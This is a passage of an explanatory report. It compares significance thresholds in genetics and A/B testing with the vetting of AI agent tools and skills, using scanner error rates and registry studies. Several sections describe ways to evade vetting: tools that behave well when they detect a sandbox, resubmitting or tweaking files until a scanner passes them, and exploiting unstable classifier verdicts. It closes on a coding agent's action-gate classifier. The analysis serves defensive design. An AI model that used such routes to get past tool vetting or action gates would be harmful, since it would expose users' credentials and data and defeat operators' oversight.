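Chen and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold by the size of the study and the cost of follow-up. They would keep 5 × 10⁻⁸ for small studies and for expensive follow-up, such as breeding animals to study one locus. They suggest 5 × 10⁻⁷ or Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% for large studies with cheap follow-up, such as checking whether the listed genes share a biological function.

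Larger studies have since found much of what the strict threshold missed. The later height study found its 1,100 loci at the same threshold, 5 × 10⁻⁸, by including about five times as many people. A much stricter threshold can require surprisingly little extra data. In one of Duggal and colleagues' examples, a threshold about 15 times stricter raised the number of patients needed by 17%, from 5,270 to 6,160. Running more sandbox trials of a tool can likewise make up for a stricter threshold, but rerunning a scanner doesn't make the tool's score more informative.

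### Findings that narrowly missed

Genetic associations that narrowly miss the significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ often turn out to be real. Of 26 associations with p-values between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ for which later data became available, 19 passed the threshold once researchers added those data. Even if the other seven were all false, almost three-quarters of these near misses were real.

Loci further from the threshold hold up much less often. *Meta-analysis of GWAS of over 16,000 individuals with autism spectrum disorder* describes an early schizophrenia study with 183 loci whose p-values were between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴. Only 20 of them passed 5 × 10⁻⁸ in the next, larger study. The autism study had no locus below 5 × 10⁻⁸, so its researchers tested the 180 markers below 10⁻⁴ in a Danish sample. Eleven had p-values below 0.05 there, compared with the nine expected by chance.

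Other kinds of evidence can help identify the real associations. *Leveraging molecular-QTL co-association to predict novel disease-associated genetic loci* describes a neural network that predicted new disease loci from data on how variants affect molecules in the body. Researchers could check 103 of the predictions in Finnish data, and 40 of them (39%) replicated, compared with 60% of associations that had passed the usual threshold.

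A failed replication does not prove that a finding was false, because the second study also has limited power. *Genome-wide association study and polygenic risk prediction of hypothyroidism* reports 176 new loci that researchers could retest. Only 35 replicated after correction for multiple testing, but 163 had effects in the same direction as in the original study. If all 176 had been false positives, only about 88 would have matched by chance.

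When researchers study many traits at once, even a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ can be too lenient. *Widespread recessive effects on common diseases* covers many diseases in 44,000 British Pakistanis and Bangladeshis. Given the size of the Finnish comparison sample, 129 of 133 loci should have replicated, but only 30 did, which is 23% of the expected number. Among the findings that survived a further Bonferroni correction for the number of diseases, the figure was 44%.

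Maciel, Schipper and colleagues (2026), in *The genetic landscape of human functional brain connectivity*, ran a separate GWAS for each of the 3,321 connections between 82 brain regions, in about 24,400 people. They applied a Bonferroni correction, claiming an association only if its p-value was below 5 × 10⁻⁸ divided by 3,321, or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. They found 208 associations, and 78 of them replicated in a separate sample of 3,708 people after another Bonferroni correction.

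Maciel and colleagues used a strict criterion to claim that a locus matters at all, but switched to FDR control for secondary questions, such as how far its effects reach. Under FDR control, the four replicated loci each appeared to affect between 3% and 17% of all connections. The same criterion also let them link 21 connections genetically to schizophrenia, though none of these links passed Bonferroni correction.

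### When a 5% false discovery rate is not 5%

Researchers who study gene expression (how active each gene is) commonly control the FDR. They often compare thousands of genes between two groups, such as tumours and healthy tissue, and treat the resulting list as leads.

Li, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods*, tested DESeq2 and edgeR, the two most popular programs for finding genes whose activity differs between groups of samples. They used 13 datasets with between 100 and 1,376 samples. One had 109 samples from melanoma patients, some taken before treatment with an immunotherapy drug and some during it. In that dataset, at a 5% false discovery rate, DESeq2 found 144 such genes and edgeR found 319, but they agreed on only 36.

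Li and colleagues then randomly shuffled the "before" and "during" labels 1,000 times. Shuffling removes any real difference between the groups, so every finding in the shuffled data is false. A method that controls the FDR at 5% should therefore find nothing in at least 95% of the shuffles. In 85% of the shuffles, DESeq2 found more than the 144 genes it had found in the real data, and edgeR found more than it had in the real data in 79%.

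The spurious findings would have been easy to believe. The genes with the largest apparent differences were the most likely to be flagged in the shuffled data, and many of the false findings were genes with immune functions, which is what someone studying an immunotherapy drug would expect.

The problem was in the p-values. Both programs assume that gene activity follows a particular distribution, which helps when each group has only two or three samples. In these larger datasets, a few extreme values violated this assumption and made p-values far too small. Bonferroni would have used the same faulty p-values.

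Li and colleagues recommended the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which uses only the order of the values. Hejblum and colleagues disputed this in *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations*. They agreed that DESeq2 and edgeR have a problem, but argued that the partly artificial data behind the recommendation contained real differences that Li and colleagues had counted as null. They found that the Wilcoxon test also exceeded its target on those data. Li and colleagues replied in *Response to "Neglecting normalization impact in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulation"* that their main finding stands because it rests on shuffled real data. Yang, Zhang and Chen (2024) propose a simpler fix in *Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods*. They pull in the extreme values before running DESeq2 or edgeR.

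A different mistake causes similar trouble in single-cell studies. Cells from one person resemble each other, but some methods treat them as independent evidence. *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* found that such methods produced hundreds of false positives when comparing groups that did not differ. A vetter who counts 1,000 near-identical sandbox runs as 1,000 independent trials makes the same mistake.

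A registry can copy the shuffling test by running known unsafe tools through its normal vetting and counting how many it approves. If the null hypothesis is "unsafe" and the limit for each tool is 5%, it should approve about 5% of them. The registry must not have used these same tools to calibrate its scanner.

### From variants to tools

The formula for the odds that a finding is true also applies to tools, but the base rates are very different. In a GWAS, nearly every null hypothesis is true. If 2% of tools are unsafe and the null is "this tool is unsafe", 98% of the nulls are false. The odds that admitting a tool is correct are then 49 to 1 before any vetting, which exceeds the consortium's target of 10 to 1.

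A GWAS is more like a search for hazards in which "safe" is the null hypothesis. If one item in 50 is hazardous and power is 0.5, α must be 0.5/(49 × 10), or about 0.001, for ten of every 11 refusals to be correct. At an action gate where one action in 1,000 is hazardous, α must be about 0.00005. The genetic evidence for very small thresholds therefore mainly supports requiring strong evidence before a refusal, and that support weakens if a missed hazard does far more harm than a false block.

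The two fields also act on discoveries differently. Geneticists can test a new locus in another sample before anyone develops a drug from it, so a false one mainly wastes the follow-up work. A tool gets access as soon as it is admitted, perhaps to passwords or a bank account. A registry could add a similar replication step by letting a tool that passes its first test run only with fake data and no network access, and requiring a second, independent test before granting more.

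That second test would protect less than replication does in genetics. A variant that passes by luck will probably fail in a new sample, because nobody designed it to pass. If two independent tests each have a 5% chance of passing a given unsafe tool, both will pass it only 0.25% of the time. But a tool written to behave well whenever it detects a sandbox can pass both tests for the same reason.

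## What loose thresholds let through: evidence from online experiments

Geneticists require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, while companies that test changes to their websites and apps usually act on one below 0.05. Several studies have estimated how many of the companies' resulting decisions are wrong.

In an A/B test, a company shows the current version of a page (A) to some randomly chosen users and a changed version (B) to others, then compares a metric such as the share of users who buy something. The null hypothesis is usually that the change makes no difference. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) reports that the larger companies start testing over 100 changes every working day. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Netflix runs thousands of tests a year. Companies run so many because a test costs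 little and most ideas fail. Kohavi and Chen give 10% to 20% as the most common success rate, and they call a 3% improvement in purchases from one test a cause for celebration.

### One winner in five

Berman and Van den Bulte (2022), in *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, examined 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform. They used three methods to estimate the false discovery rate, the share of significant results with no true effect. The rate was between 18% and 25% at the 5% significance level and between 28% and 37% at the 10% level. They attribute this mostly to the share of true nulls, about 70%, and less to low power.

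Suppose 700 of 1,000 changes do nothing. At the 5% level, 35 of those 700 will look significant. If the tests have 80% power, they also detect 240 of the 300 changes that do something. That makes 275 significant results, of which 35, or 13%, are false. At the 10% level, 23% are false. Perfect power would reduce the false share at the 5% level only from 13% to 10%.

The measured rates, 18% to 25%, are higher than these. Reaching that range from 13% would require average power of only about 35% to 53%, or more than 5% of the useless changes reaching significance. So low power or some misuse of the tests probably contributed too, although neither explains the first 10%.

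Kohavi and colleagues did a similar calculation with published success rates from several companies. They counted only statistically significant improvements, so a change with no effect had a 2.5% chance of being counted as an improvement.

| Company | Changes that work | False winners at 80% power | False winners at 50% power | False winners at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% | 9% | 20% |
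| Bing | 15% | 15% | 22% | 41% |
| Netflix, Booking.com and Google Ads | 10% | 22% | 31% | 53% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26% | 37% | 59% |

A tool registry would come below the last row if the null is "safe", since 98% of the nulls are true in the 500-tool example. With "unsafe" as the null, only 2% are true, but if attackers flooded the registry, that share would be much closer to an A/B testing platform's. If 70% of submissions were unsafe, about 13% of the tools admitted by the example scanner would be unsafe.

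Small samples make the problem worse. One published test with 919 visits found that rounding the corners of buttons and other page elements increased clicks by 55% (p = 0.037). Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the comparison on three websites, each with more than 1.9 million users. The increases were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was significant at the 0.05 level. Detecting even a 10% increase reliably would have taken over 20,000 users per version, so a result in a test as small as the original would have to be greatly exaggerated to reach significance.

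Companies can reduce false winners without applying a much stricter threshold to every test. In a comment on the 2022 paper, Kohavi says that Airbnb search set its threshold at 0.01 and reran any test with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.10. Berman and Van den Bulte likewise suggest two-stage designs with several variations. Kohavi and Chen propose extending selected experiments, which reduces false positives and increases power while adding little to the average running time. A registry could do the same for borderline tools, provided it decides in advance which results require more data.

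### Stopping when the result looks good

Deciding this afterwards is a form of p-hacking, or adjusting a study until it gives a significant result. If someone checks an A/B test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, a change with no effect passes about 19% of the time.

*p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) looked for this behaviour in 2,101 experiments on the testing platform Optimizely. Customers could watch a test's "confidence" figure change from day to day and stop the test whenever they liked. Whether the figure is slightly below or slightly above 90% on a given day is mostly luck, so if people are much more likely to stop just above 90% than just below it, the figure itself is probably the reason.

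The study estimates that about 73% of experimenters stopped their experiments just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. In the affected experiments, stopping early raised the false discovery rate from 33% to 40%. An earlier version, *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (2018), estimated that 57% of experimenters did this and that the rate rose to 42%. That version estimated the increase by comparing each experiment's results on its last day with those from the day before.

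The evidence for the jump at 90% is weaker than these figures suggest. In the earlier version, the researchers tried 15 window widths around the threshold and two statistical models. With a p-value cutoff of 0.1, they found a jump in nine of the windows, each time with only one of the two models. Even if the estimates are right, early stopping added only seven percentage points to the share of winners that were false, which would have been a third without it.

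Miller and Hosanagar (2025), in *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing*, found "essentially no evidence" of p-hacking in 2,270 experiments by 242 firms on another platform. If people stop as soon as they reach significance, final p-values should cluster just below the usual thresholds, and they didn't. People on the platform did have a reason to stop early, because its dashboard moved a metric from "pending" to "actionable" as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05, according to the working paper, *A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* (2020).

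The working paper also reports that if experimenters had meant to stop early in 30% of the experiments, the method would have detected the p-hacking about 95% of the time. The detection rate fell to 76% if they had meant to do so in 20% of experiments, and to only about 20% if they had meant to in 10%. The method should therefore have detected p-hacking as common as that in the 2018 study, but it could have missed occasional p-hacking. Experimenters also had less opportunity to p-hack than one might expect, because only 29.9% of the experiments had a p-value below 0.05 on any day.

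The two studies looked at different customers and measured different things, so both could be right. Miller and Hosanagar suggest that organizational learning and economic incentives may explain why firms behave better than academics. A shop that fools itself about its checkout page loses money. Berman and colleagues point out that an advertising agency testing its own campaigns can have the opposite incentive, because it benefits from reporting a success. A tool's publisher is in a similar position, and an attacker has even less reason to stop a test honestly.

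### Rescanning a tool until it passes

As shown earlier, 299 clean sandbox trials are enough to reject a hazard rate of 1% at the 5% level. Suppose a registry lets the publisher start again after each failure and counts only the latest run of clean trials. A tool that does harm in exactly 1% of its uses will eventually pass, after about 1,900 trials on average. Its certificate will still show 299 clean trials, but they no longer justify rejecting a 1% hazard rate at the 5% level.

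A running e-value avoids this because every failure stays in the record, however often the publisher tries again.

Scanners have a similar weakness. If an unsafe tool has an independent 5% chance of passing each scan, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Resubmitting the same file won't work if the scanner always gives it the same verdict, but the publisher can change a few lines and try again. The publisher also learns a little from each refusal about what the scanner reacts to, so later attempts may be more likely to pass than the first.

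A registry therefore has to count attempts. It could treat all versions of a tool as one family and give each attempt a smaller share of the 5%, as alpha-spending does. It also has to recognise resubmissions, which is hard if the attacker uses a new name and account.

In 2015 Optimizely responded to early stopping by introducing sequential tests, which allow customers to check results repeatedly. It also now controls the false discovery rate, because customers launch only the winners and need to know how many of them are false.

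### Spotify's guardrails

Most changes affect more than one metric. A new home screen might increase the time people spend on music but reduce the time they spend on podcasts. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify combines the results into one decision. Spotify ships a change only if

- at least one success metric has significantly improved
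- every guardrail metric is shown not to have worsened by more than a set margin
- no metric has significantly deteriorated
- no test of the experiment's own quality has failed, such as a check that users were split between versions in the planned proportions.

For each guardrail, the null hypothesis is that the change has made the metric worse by at least the margin. This is like presuming a tool unsafe.

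The success metrics need a correction to the significance level because any one of them can justify shipping. With five success metrics, Spotify would test each at 1% to keep the overall level at 5%. The guardrails need no such correction because a change must pass all of them, so one that damages podcast listening can ship only if it passes the podcast test. The FDA likewise asks for no correction when a drug has to succeed on every endpoint.

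Each added guardrail also gives a good change another chance to fail. If ten independent guardrails each have 80% power, a harmless change passes all ten less than 11% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the permitted failure rate among the tests. With ten guardrails and one success metric, keeping overall power at 80% means each test can have a failure rate of at most 20%/11, or 1.8%. For one-sided tests at the 5% level, this takes about 2.3 times as many users as a single test with 80% power.

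The third condition reverses the burden of proof by treating a metric as unharmed until the data show otherwise, so a false rejection blocks a good change. Spotify corrects the significance level for multiple testing in these tests and in the quality tests, because a single rejection can stop a launch. It does not correct the level where every test must reject.

### Ten safety checks on one tool

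Suppose a tool has to pass ten separate checks, for data theft, file deletion, hidden instructions and so on. If a safe tool has a 95% chance of passing each check, and the checks are independent, it passes all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The table shows the result for the 490 safe tools from the earlier example.

| Number of checks | Safe tools that pass them all | False blocks among 490 safe tools | Pass rate each check needs for 95% overall |
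|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 48 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 77% | 111 | 99.0% |
| 10 | 60% | 197 | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 314 | 99.7% |

If the checks tend to block the same safe tools, fewer safe tools are blocked overall. Between 50% and 95% of safe tools pass all ten checks, depending on how much these false blocks overlap.

The extra checks do little against a hazard they can't detect. Suppose a tool steals data but is otherwise harmless, and the data-theft check misses it 5% of the time. Together, the other nine checks pass it 63% of the time, as they would a safe tool, so its overall chance of admission is about 3.2%. They lower the chance from 5% only by blocking the tool for hazards it doesn't have. Each of them is worthwhile only if the hazard it looks for is common or serious enough to justify its false blocks.

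Correcting across checks is therefore different from correcting across tools. Suppose a registry wants at most a 5% chance of admitting any unsafe tool among 500. An unsafe tool is admitted only if it passes the check for its own hazard, so each check needs a limit of 0.05/500, or 0.0001. Applying Bonferroni to all 5,000 tests would lower the limit to 0.00001, and each check would then need 11,508 clean trials instead of 9,206 to exclude a hazard rate of 0.1%. That guarantee is stricter than the registry wanted, and if the number of trials is fixed, the lower limit makes safe tools fail more often.

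A second attempt can recover many of the false blocks. If a tool may repeat each failed check once, with fresh and independent evidence, a safe tool passes all ten 97.5% of the time. The data thief's chance of passing its own check rises from 5% to almost 10%. The registry can restore the original limit by allowing an unsafe tool only a 2.5% chance of passing each attempt, but this also makes each attempt somewhat harder for safe tools. This kind of retry is legitimate because the registry has allowed for it in advance, which is not the case when a publisher keeps scanning until something passes.

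### The price of a useless button

A false winner in an A/B test is usually a change that does nothing. *In defense of false positives (why you can't fail with A/B tests)* (2014) contrasts this with a drug trial, where a false positive could mean a drug that doesn't work and causes hallucinations. A company that wrongly adopts a bigger "sign up" button loses very little. This is also why Netflix's analysis of its own returns supported a threshold looser than 0.05.

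Kohavi and Chen argue that false positives are expensive in many areas of software. Berman and colleagues give the example of a new shipping policy, which may require a company to build infrastructure that turns out to be useless. A false positive may also lead a company to stop looking for a better idea. Assuming this happens after every false discovery, Berman and colleagues estimate that the average loss is 1.95% of the metric the company was trying to improve.

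Some false winners do harm. Kohavi and colleagues cite a calculation that when power falls below 10%, the chance that a significant result points in the wrong direction approaches 50%. A company can usually detect such a mistake later by keeping a small group of users on the old version, and can then switch everyone back. But if an AI agent's tool has stolen passwords, withdrawing the tool doesn't undo the theft.

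If a useless change does a tenth as much harm as a good one does good, launching 100 changes, 20 of them false winners, has the same net benefit as launching 78 good ones. If 20 of 100 admitted tools were unsafe, and admitting an unsafe tool were 99 times as harmful as blocking a safe one, the unsafe tools would do as much harm as 1,980 false blocks, while admitting the other 80 would have avoided only 80.

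## How rare unsafe tools are and how well scanners find them

How strict vetting should be depends partly on the share of tools that are unsafe. Estimates of that share from several studies of public skill registries in 2026 range from 0.1% to nearly half.

### From flagged to suspicious

In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. The marketplaces' own scanners had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Differences between the skills explain only part of that spread, because results also varied by scanner within ClawHub, where the marketplace's own scanner flagged 42% of the skills it checked and a Cisco scanner flagged 17%.

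Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many flags were mistaken because scanners check each skill in isolation. For example, code that reads passwords looks alarming by itself but is normal in a password manager. So the researchers examined each skill that both Cisco's scanner and a language model had rated as risky, together with the software project it came from. They excluded ClawHub's skills, which had no such projects. Of 2,887 pairs of skill and project, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

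The 0.52% is a share of the pairs that two tools had already flagged. It can't be read as the share of all skills that are unsafe, because nobody examined the unflagged ones this way. The context check can also be wrong. A language model made the judgement from excerpts of the documentation and at most 300 lines of project code, and an attacker can surround a malicious skill with a convincing project. The check could also miss a bad skill in a good project, because it counted a pair as suspicious only if the project itself looked suspicious. Two people reviewed 18 of the projects and found them all benign, but by the clean-trial formula, up to about 15% of projects could still be bad.

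### Flags that reviewers could not settle

In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) had people review the flags. Their detector runs a small language model over a skill and measures how much attention, or internal weight, the model gives each passage. The idea is that a hidden command can work only if the model attends to it. A stronger model then judges the five passages that drew the most attention.

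They scanned 134,934 skills, and two of the authors reviewed 359 that had been flagged either by this detector or by the stronger model reading the whole skill. They classed 131 as malicious, 80 as dual-use (such as tools for security testing) and 27 as false alarms. The other 121 remained in dispute. The paper reports a precision of 83%, meaning that 17% of flags were mistaken, but this figure covers only the 158 skills classed as malicious or as false alarms. Other ways of counting give very different results:

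| Dual-use skills | Disputed skills | Share of flags that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | Left out | 17% (27 of 158) |
| Rightly flagged | Left out | 11% (27 of 238) |
| Rightly flagged | All rightly flagged | 8% (27 of 359) |
| Rightly flagged | All false alarms | 41% (148 of 359) |
| False alarms | All false alarms | 64% (228 of 359) |

A registry's operators could not tell from this review whether using the detector would keep mistaken refusals to at most 20% of all refusals.

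In a smaller audit, *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt (2026) ran a pattern-matching scanner on 433 tools from 33 Model Context Protocol servers and judged 6 of its 27 flags genuine. Of the 21 mistaken flags, eight were for instructions to call one tool before another, which is normal documentation, and ten were for the tools' stated functions, such as taking screenshots. Cankurt's 78% "false positive rate" is the share of flags that were mistaken, not the share of safe tools that were flagged. The latter was at most about 5%, if the unflagged tools were safe.

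The audit is weak evidence about how many tools are unsafe. Its only reviewer did not check the unflagged tools, and calls one flag on a database tool a false positive in one place and a genuine concern in another. Also, the six genuine concerns were powerful functions that an attacker could misuse rather than planted attacks. One example is a file search that can find credentials.

### Three scanners on one registry

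In the ClawHub study of 67,453 skills, Koc and colleagues compared three scanners with the registry's final verdict, which an automated reviewer issued. The reviewer judged 41,743 skills clean, 25,504 suspicious and 206 malicious. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half of the total, but 81.9% of these were flagged by only one. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the registry.

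The scanners disagree largely because they inspect different things. VirusTotal runs about 70 antivirus engines over the files in a skill, and flagged 73% of the malicious skills but only 13% of the suspicious ones. NVIDIA's SkillSpector reads a skill's instructions and the permissions it requests, and flagged 75% of the suspicious skills but only 7% of the malicious ones. The third scanner searches text and code for dangerous patterns, such as exposed passwords. VirusTotal may therefore be the only scanner to flag an infected file in a skill with innocent instructions, and SkillSpector may be the only one to flag excessive permissions in a skill with no infected files. Fifty of the 206 malicious skills escaped all three scanners, and the reviewer identified them from other evidence, such as their origin.

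*Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translated scanners' reports into a common set of categories so that different names for the same problem would not count as disagreement. For 386 marketplace skills, about 80% of the risks still appeared in only one of four scanners' reports. For 317 skills labelled malicious, the figure was 82% with three scanners. One of the marketplace skills passes an access token to a script in a way that can expose it. One scanner recommended blocking the skill for this, and the other three let it through.

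### Blocking on one flag, two or three

A registry with three scanners has to decide how many flags it needs to block a skill. The table shows the consequences of each choice, calculated from Koc and colleagues' counts. Some entries are bounds because the published counts do not show every overlap between the scanners' flags.

| Block a skill if | Malicious skills missed (of 206) | Malicious or suspicious skills missed (of 25,710) | Clean skills blocked (of 41,743) |
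|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal flags it | 56 | 22,332 | 1,847 |
| SkillSpector flags it | 192 | 6,487 | 13,633 |
| Any scanner flags it | 50 | 5,383 | 15,273 |
| At least two flag it | at least 172 | at least 20,357 | at most 1,562 |
| All three flag it | at least 192 | at least 25,242 | at most 468 |

If only malicious skills count as unsafe, blocking on any flag is a poor choice because it catches six more malicious skills than VirusTotal alone but blocks an additional 13,426 clean ones. If suspicious skills also count as unsafe, VirusTotal alone misses 87% of them, and most of the protection comes from SkillSpector.

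Blocking a skill only when every scanner flags it nearly eliminates false blocks but misses at least 93% of the malicious skills. Requiring agreement makes sense when several instruments measure the same thing and each makes random errors. These scanners look for different hazards, so they are closer to the ten separate safety checks in the previous section.

A registry could instead respond differently to each scanner's flags. It might block a skill outright if VirusTotal flags it, but send it to a human reviewer if SkillSpector does. On ClawHub, however, reviewers would have to check another 29,570 skills, 44% of the registry.

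These comparisons also depend on the automated verdict. The reviewer saw the scanners' results before deciding, so VirusTotal's apparent success with malicious skills may partly reflect the reviewer's trust in VirusTotal.

### Detectors on labelled skills

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills, most of them from synthetic datasets. The best detector overall missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the benign ones. With 500 tools, ten of them unsafe, those rates would mean 0.7 missed hazards and 31 false blocks. That is better than the example scanner from earlier sections, which blocks 98 safe tools to get missed hazards down to 0.5. ClawHub's own rule-based engine flagged no benign skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones.

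Even the best detector would be wrong about most of the skills it blocks when malicious skills are rare. On a registry of 67,453 skills, 206 of them malicious, it would catch about 192 of the malicious ones and wrongly block about 4,200 others, so 96% of its blocks would be mistaken.

Error rates measured on one set of skills may also say little about another. Three studies tested Cisco's skill scanner:

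| Test | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, rules only | 36% | 12% |
| Yang and colleagues, with a language model | 88–95% | 17–18% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), without a language model | 91% | 55% |
| The same study, with a language model | 85% | 67% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 15% | 0% (of 13 skills) |

The studies used different skills and models, and different thresholds for how serious a finding had to be to count. An operator who took a miss rate from one row could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

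Detectors trained on labelled examples have a similar problem. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pooled skills from 13 public sources. When the test skills came from sources absent from the training data, its strongest detector still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. *SkillScreen* (2026) presents a detector designed to miss very little. In one of the paper's tests, the detector caught 96% to 98% of malicious skills but flagged 32% to 40% of benign ones.

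Yang and colleagues also studied why detectors fail. More than a third of the findings behind false blocks concerned access to credentials or local settings. One detector, for example, blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that issued the key. In 64% to 90% of the misses by detectors that use language models, the detector had found the malicious content but rated it too low or dismissed it. One common reason for dismissing an attack was that the skill contained no executable code, even though its instructions told the user or agent to run code from elsewhere.

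Some verdicts also change from one run to the next. Yang and colleagues ran each detector that uses a language model three times on the same skills. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which ClawHub uses, changed its verdict on 64% of the skills in one set from public registries. Much of this instability didn't show in its average accuracy. An attacker may therefore be able to get a file through just by resubmitting it unchanged.

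### Hazards among unflagged skills

Most registry studies check only flagged skills, which can reveal false blocks but not missed hazards. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) is a rare exception. Two annotators examined 180 ClawHub skills, including 100 that none of three scanners had flagged, without seeing the scanners' results. They decided whether each skill raised a definite concern that warranted human review, a much broader standard than malice.

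By that standard, about 24% of the unflagged skills should have been flagged. The scanner that used a language model did best of the three, catching 61% of the skills that should have been flagged. VirusTotal caught 25% and the pattern-based scanner 22%.

The sample came from a pool of 276 skills whose exact files Xiong and Zhang could still verify, so the results may not hold for the whole registry. Their rates imply that about 107 of those 276 skills should have been flagged. Blocking every skill that any scanner flagged would have stopped about 70 of them and let about 37 through. It would also have blocked about 52 of the 169 acceptable skills.

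Another way to estimate misses is to measure the overlap between two detectors' findings, as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Of the 131 skills that Etteib and colleagues confirmed as malicious, their detector found 109 and the full reading found 81, with 59 found by both. The full reading thus found 54% of the skills the detector found. If it found the same share of all malicious skills, there were about 150, and neither method found about 19 of them. The true total is probably higher, because the same model made the final judgement in both methods and is likely to miss the same skills twice. In a laboratory test, the detector caught only 11 of 21 skills with planted attacks.

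A registry could measure how many malicious tools it misses by having people review a random sample of the tools it admits. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of admitted tools are malicious, they would have to review 2,995 tools and find none that were malicious. This assumes they would recognise any malicious tool in the sample.

### Few verified labels

Even careful labels change when researchers recheck them. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, but Yang and colleagues later relabelled those 157 and upheld only 95. They classed 34 of the rest as benign and excluded the others as suspicious or merely risky. Wang and colleagues found 34 skills that some sources labelled malicious and others labelled benign. They also declined to count about 46,000 skills as verified benign, because for most of them the only evidence was that no scanner or marketplace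 had flagged them.

This shortage matters most when the null hypothesis is "this tool is unsafe". Yang and colleagues verified 243 malicious skills from public registries. Calibrating on these gives a smallest possible conformal p-value of 1/244, so a Bonferroni correction at 5% can approve a tool only when at most 12 are tested. Wang and colleagues' collection has 7,505 malicious skills, which raises the limit to 375 tools, but many are constructed attacks or variants of one another, so new malicious skills are unlikely to be exchangeable with them.

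### A different base rate for each definition

Estimates of how many skills are unsafe differ mainly because studies count different things. The table adds two figures, one from a vulnerability survey cited by Yang and colleagues and one from an early audit of ClawHub by the security firm Koi, cited by Koc and colleagues.

| What counts as unsafe | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Flagged by ClawHub's scanners, March 2026 | 46.8% |
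| Suspicious or malicious, according to ClawHub's automated reviewer | 38.1% |
| At least one security vulnerability (survey of 31,132 skills) | 26.1% |
| Malicious, according to Koi's audit of 2,857 ClawHub skills | 11.9% |
| Malicious, according to ClawHub's automated reviewer | 0.31% |
| Confirmed malicious by Liu and colleagues | 0.16% |
| The same skills after Yang and colleagues' relabelling | 0.10% |
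| Confirmed malicious by Etteib and colleagues | 0.10% |

The last three figures are closer to minimums than to estimates, because they leave out whatever the detectors missed. Koi's figure is high because its audit uncovered a wave of attacks that put hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub. A registry's base rate can therefore jump within weeks. Safe skills can also become unsafe after a scan. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose marketplace listings pointed to abandoned GitHub projects that a stranger could take over.

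The definition of "unsafe" can decide whether vetting is needed at all. If 0.1% of tools are unsafe, admitting everything meets a 5% target for both the false discovery rate and alpha-investing, and the cost rule at 99 to 1 also admits untested tools. Family-wise control at 5% would still require vetting for a random set of 500 tools, which would have a 39% chance of containing at least one unsafe tool, but not for an agent with 20 tools, where the chance would be 2%. If 38% of tools are unsafe, admitting everything fails all of these criteria.

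Estimates of the harm from missing an unsafe tool must use the same definition of "unsafe" as the base rate. Suppose a malicious skill does as much harm as 99 false blocks, and a suspicious one as much as a single false block. With ClawHub's numbers, the average skill in the combined group then does less harm than two false blocks. Pairing the 38% base rate with the harm from a stolen password would make vetting far too strict.

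### The nearest thing to a comparison

No published study appears to have compared family-wise control, false discovery rate control and alpha-investing on a real tool registry. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) comes closest, but it tests whether skills are useful, not whether they are safe. An agent attempts the same tasks with and without a skill, and the null hypothesis is that the skill does not help.

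Chettupalli and Dingari applied several rules to published results for 87 skills, with 18 paired comparisons for each. Benjamini-Hochberg, applied to all the skills at once, certified 21. A sequential test of each skill at 5%, with no correction for the number of skills, admitted 17. e-LOND, which controlled the false discovery rate as skills arrived one at a time, admitted only 2.4 on average, mainly because 18 comparisons give little evidence. They estimate that a typical helpful skill would need 56 test tasks to pass on its own and 135 with error control across the whole library.

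In their simulations, a useless skill submitted 20 times passed at least once in 42% of cases when each test had its own 5% limit. Alpha-spending across all the attempts reduced this to 2.4%.

A similar comparison for safety would be harder to run, because a tester can see whether an agent completed a task but not whether a skill contains a hidden hazard.

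## What false blocks and missed hazards cost while an agent works

A registry's operators may never find out that a skill they admitted was malicious. Action gates are easier to study because a log records which command the agent tried, what the user had asked for and whether the gate allowed it. Several groups have measured both false blocks and missed hazards in coding agents.

### One gate, two stages

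Claude Code's auto mode sends riskier commands to a two-stage classifier. The first stage answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags a command, the second stage reasons about the same input before deciding. Neither stage receives the agent's own explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

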